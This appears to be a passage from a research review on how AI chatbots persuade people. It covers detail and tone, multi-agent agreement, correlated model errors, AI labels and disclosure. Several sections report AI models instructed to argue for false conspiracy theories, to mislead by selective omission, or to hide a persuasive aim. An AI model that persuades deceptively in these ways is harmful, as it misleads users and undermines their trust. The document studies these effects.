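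Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the last case, persuasion by evidence is much harder to distinguish from persuasion by agreement. A user who thinks "there are so many studies, it must be true" hasn't weighed the studies and is relying on a shortcut much like "97% of scientists agree".

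Some evidence suggests that people become harder for an AI to persuade with practice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI became less persuasive over successive questions, while the human persuaders did not. People followed a deceptive AI less often over time but continued to follow a truthful one, so they may have had some sense of when the AI was deceiving them.

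The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p relative to a control group. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve increased it by 21.3p.

### Detail and tone in short answers

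Most of these experiments used long conversations, but Wu and colleagues tested short answers, which are closer to what a user sees after typing a quick question. Their detailed answers contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the sparse ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic.

Extra detail moved beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and more than doubled the odds that a participant would switch sides. This fits the results from longer conversations, but the more detailed answers in this experiment had more sources as well as more facts. Even the sparse answers cited a source, so none gave only a verdict.

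Tone mattered too. Beliefs moved by 10.6 points on average after hesitant answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones with phrases like "I can confidently say". Only the neutral tone clearly made people more likely to switch sides than the hesitant tone did. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the neutral and emphatic tones with each other, only with the hesitant tone, so the neutral tone may not be better than the emphatic one. But emphasis seems to make a plainly stated claim no more persuasive, so "GM food is safe to eat" may persuade people at least as well as "GM food is undoubtedly safe to eat".

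### Conversations about climate change

The research most similar to classic studies of consensus messages involves AI conversations with people who doubt climate science. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies. In one, Czarnek and colleagues found that talking to ChatGPT weakened people's specific reservations about climate change, and about 36% of the effect remained a month later. In the other, Hornsey and colleagues found that it reduced general climate scepticism, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, a press summary of the second study, calls the effects small and inconsistent.

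The studies had different control groups, which may explain some of the contrast. Czarnek and colleagues' control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Hornsey and colleagues' control group read a press release about a climate science report, which could itself have changed people's minds. An AI that does only slightly better than a summary of the science might still be more persuasive than no information.

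The results may also depend on what people doubt. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The most common, that it has natural causes, was given by only 15%. Another 10% felt overwhelmed, and others worried about the economic cost of climate policies. A message that 97% of climate scientists blame human activity addresses the first reservation but not the other two. An AI that first asks about a person's reservation can choose evidence that addresses it.

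Even so, this approach doesn't seem to work on some beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of most of the false or unsupported beliefs tested. The exceptions were beliefs common among Republicans about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, two of the main subjects of consensus messages. ChatGPT had more success with economic policy in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), where it shifted the views of people who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists.

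People can also dislike a conversation and still change their views. Barncard (2024), in *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter*, reports on an earlier experiment in which people sceptical of human-caused climate change found the chatbot disappointing but ended up more supportive of the scientific consensus. In the Polish vaccine experiment, the message also annoyed people and still had an effect, but it raised only perceived consensus.

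Remshard and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a chatbot's influence doesn't come only from the facts it provides. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change, and gave some of them a chatbot with information about how much different actions reduce emissions. These participants became better at ranking the actions than people who received no help (d = 0.23). They were also more willing to take high-impact actions than people who had searched the web instead (d = 0.22). The chatbot and web search groups ranked the actions about equally well, so the chatbot must have motivated people in some way other than improving their rankings, perhaps by suggesting steps that suited their circumstances.

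### When AI argues for something false

An AI that persuades with evidence is reassuring only if the evidence is sound. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

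| AI model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most models were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor. How much an answer changes someone's belief therefore doesn't show whether the answer is accurate.

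The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers revealed the deception and had the AI correct its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Hearing the case against their theory also made participants much more willing to share posts against it, while hearing the case for it made them little or no more willing to promote it.

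Developers can also make a difference. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

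Still, the truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief a little, mostly with accurate claims. An AI can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, an assistant could make GM food sound dangerous by describing the few studies that reported harm and omitting the many that found none. Every sentence in its answer might be accurate, and a user who had asked for evidence instead of a percentage could not easily notice what was missing.

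## What happens when several AI systems agree

A user who wonders what one assistant left out can ask another. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all say that GM food is safe, the answer seems more trustworthy than if only one did. The agreement may sway the user because they treat it as evidence (informational influence) or because they feel uncomfortable being the only one who disagrees (normative influence). That discomfort has no bearing on whether GM food is safe, but the agreement is evidence if the assistants reached their answers separately.

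In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that a group can sway people even when it is plainly wrong. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). With a single ally, the figure fell to about 5.5%. The right answer was obvious, so pressure to fit in probably explains much of the effect. In a later version, people conformed on 58% of trials when the majority belonged to their own group and on 8% when it was made up of outsiders. If people see chatbots as outsiders, or just as tools, agreement among chatbots should create little of this pressure.

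### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song and colleagues tested this with 93 people, who discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The AI agents supported each participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to one, three or five agents. They scripted the arguments in advance, so every group heard the same points, whether from one agent or divided among several. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of agents.

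When the agents disagreed with participants, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position if there were three agents, and 0.16 points away from it if there was one. The gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, but with only about 30 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.1 points. Five agents did not persuade people more than three did, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of one.

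When the agents agreed with participants, views became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was statistically significant. If adding agents steadily strengthened people's views, three should have had more effect than one, so this pattern may be partly noise.

The results also varied by topic. Three agents changed more minds about video games than one did, but the number of agents made no detectable difference to opinions about self-driving cars. On both topics, people who talked to five agents reported more pressure to agree than people who talked to one, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

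Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups. Song and colleagues conclude that several agents create social pressure without making an opinion seem better supported. One participant felt "like an outsider" when the agent hosting the discussion announced that the others all agreed, and another compared the agents to "a high school clique". But when the researchers asked directly about pressure to agree, only 20% of the people with five agents said they had felt any.

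Song and colleagues suggest that five agents were no more persuasive than three because unanimous opposition from five provoked reactance. They did not measure reactance, so this is only a possible interpretation. Participants with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people within that group tended to report more pressure. Age could account for some of the effects that seem to come from the number of agents.

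### When the agents disagree with one another

All of Song and colleagues' agents took the same side. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) varied how far the agents agreed. Its 127 participants each held group chats with three agents running on GPT-4o. Some participants faced three agents who opposed them throughout. Others had two supporters and one opponent. In a third version, the two supporters joined the opponent one after the other.

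On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. This suggests that people treated the agents' agreement at least partly as evidence, since agreement is a better guide to facts than to personal values.

Lee and Lee's comparison is harder to interpret than Song and colleagues', because someone facing three opponents also reads more arguments against their view. Their clearest result also counts belief change in either direction. When they took direction into account, the estimated effect of unanimous opposition fell just short of statistical significance.

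Confidence followed a different pattern, rising quickly when the agents were unanimously opposed. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than among people with a single opponent. Agents switching one after another can look like mounting evidence even if they add nothing new.

Participants' written comments show reactance more directly than Song and colleagues' data do. Some people thought repetitive or unresponsive agents were coordinating against them, and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the lone opponent, which seemed more independent. The same amount of agreement can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how the user thinks it came about.

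### Advice on questions with a right answer

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used questions with known answers, so we can tell whether following the AI was a good idea. Their 348 Japanese participants each judged 50 real cases from one of three tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while participants alone were right on about 64%.

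Participants were much more likely to give up their own answer when the advisers were unanimous. The table shows the results for panels of three. A split panel is two against one, and "the panel's answer" is the majority's.

| Task | Switched to the panel's answer: unanimous | Switched: split | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Kept it: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
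| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 84% of the time. When they were right and the panel was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser disagreed with the others. They were also more likely to accept good advice from a unanimous panel, switching to the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% when the panel was split.

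The overall gain from this extra deference was small. When participants and the panel initially disagreed about someone's income, the final answer was right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't assign agreement at random, so the cases the advisers agreed on may have differed in other ways that made people more willing to switch.

Three AI advisers raised accuracy in the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, and in the dating task from a median of 64% to 68%, but made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers brought no further improvement. When the five split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy. Some participants found conflicting advice confusing.

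A lone dissenter in a panel of five advisers had some of the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments. Participants switched to the majority's answer less often than when all five agreed. The rate fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. It also fell from 88% to 74% in the income task, but that difference could be due to chance. Unanimous panels also raised participants' confidence in their final answers, while panels that split two to one lowered it.

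Contrary to Song and colleagues, Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people treated agreement among the advisers as a sign of correctness. Their participants rated the advisers' pushiness at only 1.1 to 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone also did not make people rely on them more, although it should have if the wish to fit in were important.

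The two conclusions are compatible, because people had more to gain from good advice about a stranger's income than from a chatbot's opinion on a social controversy. People could react either way to AI agreement about GM food. Someone who only wants to know whether it is safe to eat may treat three matching answers as evidence, while someone who has campaigned against it may feel outnumbered.

### An AI that lets itself be persuaded

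AI systems can also come to agree during a conversation with the user. In an experiment by Sasaki and Inaba (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, 480 people in Japan talked to an AI that encouraged them to eat better. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first AI tried to persuade it too. Yuu was sceptical at first. It accepted the argument at the third of five turns in two versions of the experiment, and never accepted it in another. In some versions, Yuu and the participant also chatted beforehand about everyday habits such as exercise and sleep.

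Participants' acceptance of the argument rose sharply when Yuu conceded. Their attitudes changed less over the whole conversation. The table compares each version with a conversation without Yuu, on a five-point scale.

| Version | Change in attitude relative to no second AI |
|---|---|
| Yuu gave way, after a friendly chat | +0.27 |
| Yuu gave way, no chat | −0.16 |
| Yuu held out, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

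Sasaki and Inaba emphasise the 0.63-point gap between the top and bottom rows, but only the bottom row differs significantly from having no second AI. The clearest finding is therefore that a sceptical second AI made people harder to persuade. This again resembles Asch's experiment, where one ally made it much easier to hold out. Staging a conversion helped only in comparison with a second AI that stayed unconvinced or one that had skipped the friendly chat. The experiment also measured what people said they would like to eat, not what they ate.

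### How much agreement is worth

Whether users are right to treat agreement as evidence depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false and consults advisers who are each right 70% of the time. One adviser's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and the ratios of independent advisers multiply:

- One adviser says yes: odds of 2.33 to 1, or 70%
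- Three independent advisers agree: 2.33³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or 93%
- Five independent advisers agree: 2.33⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or 99%
- Any number of perfect copies agree: 2.33 to 1, or 70%

Users see the same matching answers whether the advisers are independent or copies of one another. How often the advisers agree is one clue, because advisers that always agree are either almost perfect or not independent. Three independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 37% of yes-or-no questions (0.7³ + 0.3³), and five would be unanimous on 17%.

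Most real systems fall between independence and perfect copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two systems are wrong together:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, the systems err independently and only the first term remains. If two advisers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the chance that both are wrong is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174, almost twice the 0.09 for independent advisers. The chance that both are right also rises, from 0.49 to 0.574. When the two agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 77% of the time (0.574 / 0.748). Independent advisers who agree would be right 84% of the time, and identical copies would be right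 70% of the time.

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were probably far from independent. They were all decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, and the researchers' program built them from the same pool of 500 training cases. GPT-4o then wrote all their explanations.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Assistants from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is natural, because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But more accurate models had more errors in common, even when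 different companies had built them, so better assistants are not necessarily more independent.

The most useful measurement for judging unanimous answers comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

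effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions, while the models scored between 2.2 and 2.5.

Agreement among the nine models was still informative. Individually they were right about 68% of the time, but when all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. A user who knew they agreed would have good reason to trust the answer more, but not to treat it as almost certain. That would be justified if the models were independent judges, since nine independent judges of this quality would be right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators on sentences that people often interpret differently, so some of the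 models' errors may be reasonable readings.

Every model in a very large panel can be wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Checking how often two assistants make the same mistake therefore doesn't show how often all of them will. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

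A majority vote doesn't reliably correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

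Choosing assistants from different companies also helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 publicly available models, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. That share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as how far their errors overlap, so a more accurate second assistant may be a better choice than one whose errors overlap less with the first's.

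Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that users can try without knowing the right answer. They asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both questions, each must be wrong about one of them. A user could ask several assistants whether GM food is safe and, in a new conversation, whether it is dangerous. But consistent answers don't prove much, because a model can get both questions wrong without contradicting itself.

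Asking the same assistant again is a weaker test than asking a different one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The model had a strong tendency to repeat its answers, and repetition was a poor guide to whether they were right.

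Letting systems confer before they answer can make their agreement even less informative. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, found that when AI agents consulted one another on medical questions, they agreed unanimously more often, but their unanimous answers were less accurate. After consultation, agreement was barely better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend judging reliability from the votes agents cast before they interact. By this standard, a product that compares answers collected separately is more informative than one that shows only the outcome of a discussion.

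Most of these tests use difficult questions, because researchers can't study shared mistakes if the models rarely make any. On GM food, three assistants may agree because they have all learned from the same scientific reviews and understood them correctly. The answer would then be right, but the second and third assistants would add almost nothing to the first. The independent evidence is in the feeding trials and other studies behind the reviews, so the user would learn more by asking what those studies found than by consulting a fourth assistant. Lee and Lee suggest products should show whether several agents rely on the same sources, which would make this repetition easier to spot.

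### AI agents as members of a human group

The similarity between models also affects what happens when they join a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 24 players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired players at random, then showed each player their partner's description and a score for how well the two descriptions matched. There was no correct description, so the game tested how groups settle on a common way of speaking. The researchers replaced some human players with AI agents and measured how similar the descriptions were at the end.

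| AI agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | +8% |
| 8 | −23% |
| 12 | −15% |
| 18 | +4% |

Three agents mostly adapted to the humans and helped them converge. With eight or twelve agents, the group had two competing styles and agreed less. With 18, it converged again, but on the agents' style. Groups led by humans described the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

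The agents had this influence without making any arguments. They began with similar descriptions, because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than the humans did. To test whether changing less mattered, the researchers told the agents in an eight-agent group to stick more closely to their own descriptions. The group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final description. Telling them to adapt more reduced that influence.

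Human players were generally less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. But they guessed their partners' identity only after the game, so some may have guessed that a partner was AI because they disliked its wording. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although the humans there agreed less with the final description than players in the group with three agents did. This pattern is consistent with normative influence, in which people adopt a common answer they don't much like. But only six humans played in that group, and all of them were trying to match their partners' words. People give way on wording much more easily than on a belief about whether food is safe.

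## How trust, disclosure and perceived bias alter the effect

People judge a claim partly by source credibility, which psychologists usually divide into expertise (whether the source is likely to know the answer) and good faith (whether the source would give that answer honestly). A shopper worried about GM food may accept that a seed company's scientist knows a lot about it, but still not believe the scientist's claim that it is safe.

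Good faith matters even if everything a source says is true, because the source also chooses what to leave out. Suppose 20 studies have tested a GM crop. Each study has an 80% chance of finding no harm if the crop is safe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. An assistant picks three at random and reports that none of them found harm. The likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.4)³ = 8, so someone who was undecided should now be 89% sure that the crop is safe. But if the assistant went looking for three studies that found no harm, it would almost certainly have found them even if the crop were dangerous. The ratio is then close to 1, so the listener should remain almost as undecided as before.

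Some researchers expect people to see machines as more objective than humans because machines have no feelings or interests of their own. They call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the label credited AI instead of a person.

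Other researchers expect people to rate text lower if AI wrote it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study of pro-vaccination messages in which people rated AI-written messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did.

If people see AI as neutral, an assistant could be a good messenger for users who distrust scientists. If they discount what it says because it is an AI, a report of expert agreement will persuade fewer people coming from an assistant than from a person.

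### The same words under different labels

Researchers can test which expectation is right by having an AI write every message and telling some participants that a human wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by an expert AI model, some as written by a human policy expert, and some had no label.

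In data that Gallegos and colleagues collected in 2024, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on average on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.0 point less than those with the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label may therefore have made no difference, and it is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a third. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels said "expert", so the study may have missed a penalty for AI that isn't described that way.

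Experiments with conversations have produced more varied results. Boissin and colleagues repeated the 2024 conspiracy study but told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. According to Ballot and colleagues, the conversations worked equally well under either label. Natasha Goel, writing in Tech Policy Press, describes a similar experiment on false political beliefs. All participants talked to ChatGPT, but each was told that the partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not if they thought they were talking to ChatGPT.

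Ballot and colleagues found the clearest penalty for AI. Their participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled either as AI or as a human (a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker). Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in a control group. Participants also rated the AI partner as less neutral (d = 0.52) and more threatening to their freedom (d = 0.26), the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

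But the comparison has a weakness, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of those told their partner was human, for doubting it. People who notice a deception may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers didn't remove equally suspicious people from the AI group. The excluded participants were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but none of these measures suspicion.

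Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. People may be warier of AI on questions about their own health, and opinions of chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. The effect of an AI label may therefore vary by subject, over time, or both.

### Arguing back less with an AI

A label can also change how people behave in the conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others to another participant.

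People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Defending a view requires thinking of more reasons for it, which makes the view harder to give up.

Tomaino traces the AI's advantage to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions, or that its developers have fixed its position in advance, so arguing with it seemed pointless. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when arguing seems worthwhile. Tomaino reports that it shrank when the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a single message they couldn't answer, which fits the small or absent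 label effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

The American magazine Reason reported a similar pattern in a 2025 debate experiment, where people's views moved closer to those of opponents they believed were AI. That evidence is weaker because participants guessed whether their opponent was AI. Someone who had lost to a fluent and well-informed opponent might have decided afterwards that it was a machine.

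The studies seem to contradict one another, but they also used different subjects and different imaginary humans.

| Study | Subject | Supposed human | Label that persuaded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion, in conversation | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories, in conversation | Expert | No detectable difference |
| Goel, in Tech Policy Press | False political beliefs, in conversation | Expert or layperson | Human expert |
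| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories, in conversation | Journalist, student or trainee social worker | Human |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policies, in a single message | Policy expert | No detectable difference |

AI had the advantage only when the supposed human was another participant and the subject had no right answer. A stranger's preference for evening exercise carries little authority, so the case for it is about as credible coming from a machine, and people feel less need to defend themselves against a machine. On a question of fact, the partner's knowledge and neutrality matter more. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people argued back under the two labels, so lower resistance did not offset the AI partner's lower perceived neutrality. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it by varying both the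 subject and the human's expertise.

### Why ratings of trust and changes in belief can differ

Many studies of AI labels measure trust but not whether anyone changed their mind. In a German experiment from February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information about the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to a chatbot called ChatAI for half of them and to a human scientist for the other half. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11, d ≈ 0.5) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also rated the scientist as more objective, which again contradicts the machine heuristic.

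The sunscreen experiment didn't measure whether a scientist would have changed more minds. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages didn't reliably match how much the messages persuaded them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but their intention to use or share the advice didn't change.

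One reason is that a trust rating reflects what someone thinks of a source in general, while a change in belief depends on a particular argument. A user who thinks chatbots are often wrong can still find one's explanation of how sunscreen works convincing. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites studies of health corrections in which an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In the conspiracy experiments, too, people with little trust in AI changed their minds after reading its evidence.

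Trust should matter more when a message contains no argument to assess. A reader told that "97% of food scientists agree" can only decide whether to trust the source. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their factual, logical messages may have been unusually resistant to labels. An AI label made little difference to those messages but might still weaken a bare report of expert agreement, which none of these experiments tested.

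The topic may also affect how much people weigh the source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the label credited an AI or a human. It cites evidence that people are more willing to rely on AI for technical questions than for moral or emotional ones, and that sources usually matter less to people who already hold strong views.

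### Warnings of political bias

Users who think an assistant is on the opposing political side have a reason to doubt its good faith. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested whether such doubts weaken persuasion. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, and participants then reported their belief again.

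Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems can be biased and are best treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed. The fourth read the third group's warning plus facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. The facts and photographs were real, but the researchers chose different ones for Democrats and Republicans.

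Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning made the drop 23% smaller, and the general warning about bias had no detectable effect. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% with the strongest warning.

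The strongest warning may have reduced the conversation's effect by more than 28%. The researchers selected people who at least moderately agreed with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation. Everyone in these groups had a conversation, so the measured fall in belief includes any such change. If that change accounted for 0.3 points of the fall, for example, the strongest warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90 points, or 38%.

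Participants who saw the strongest version of the warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their views (d = −0.20). Their general trust in AI chatbots fell less (d = −0.10). The effect on the belief itself was 0.22 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the effect on ratings of persuasiveness.

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. As in Tomaino's experiments, more arguing was associated with less persuasion. The warning seems to have led people to treat ChatGPT as an opponent, and it had about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans.

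The failure of the general warning matches an earlier experiment from the German sunscreen research, in which half of the 508 participants saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be unreliable. The notice did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's data, but the result was similar among those who answered correctly. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users little reason to doubt any particular one.

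### Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, or that it wants to persuade

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had earlier asked people how they would feel about campaign chatbots, but in this study 1,500 British adults talked to one.

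Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on an OpenAI model. Everyone was told that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no further notice. Another saw a card saying that their partner was an AI, which a banner repeated throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with the added warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Their card also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it was supposed to hide its aim. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

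Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. When a statement of intent was added to the label, support rose by only 6.3 points. The table shows the effect of adding the statement. Outcomes other than support and warmth are on seven-point scales.

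| Outcome | Effect of disclosing intent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy (100-point scale) | −6.8 | −9.3 to −4.4 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (100-point scale) | −5.0 | −7.8 to −2.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
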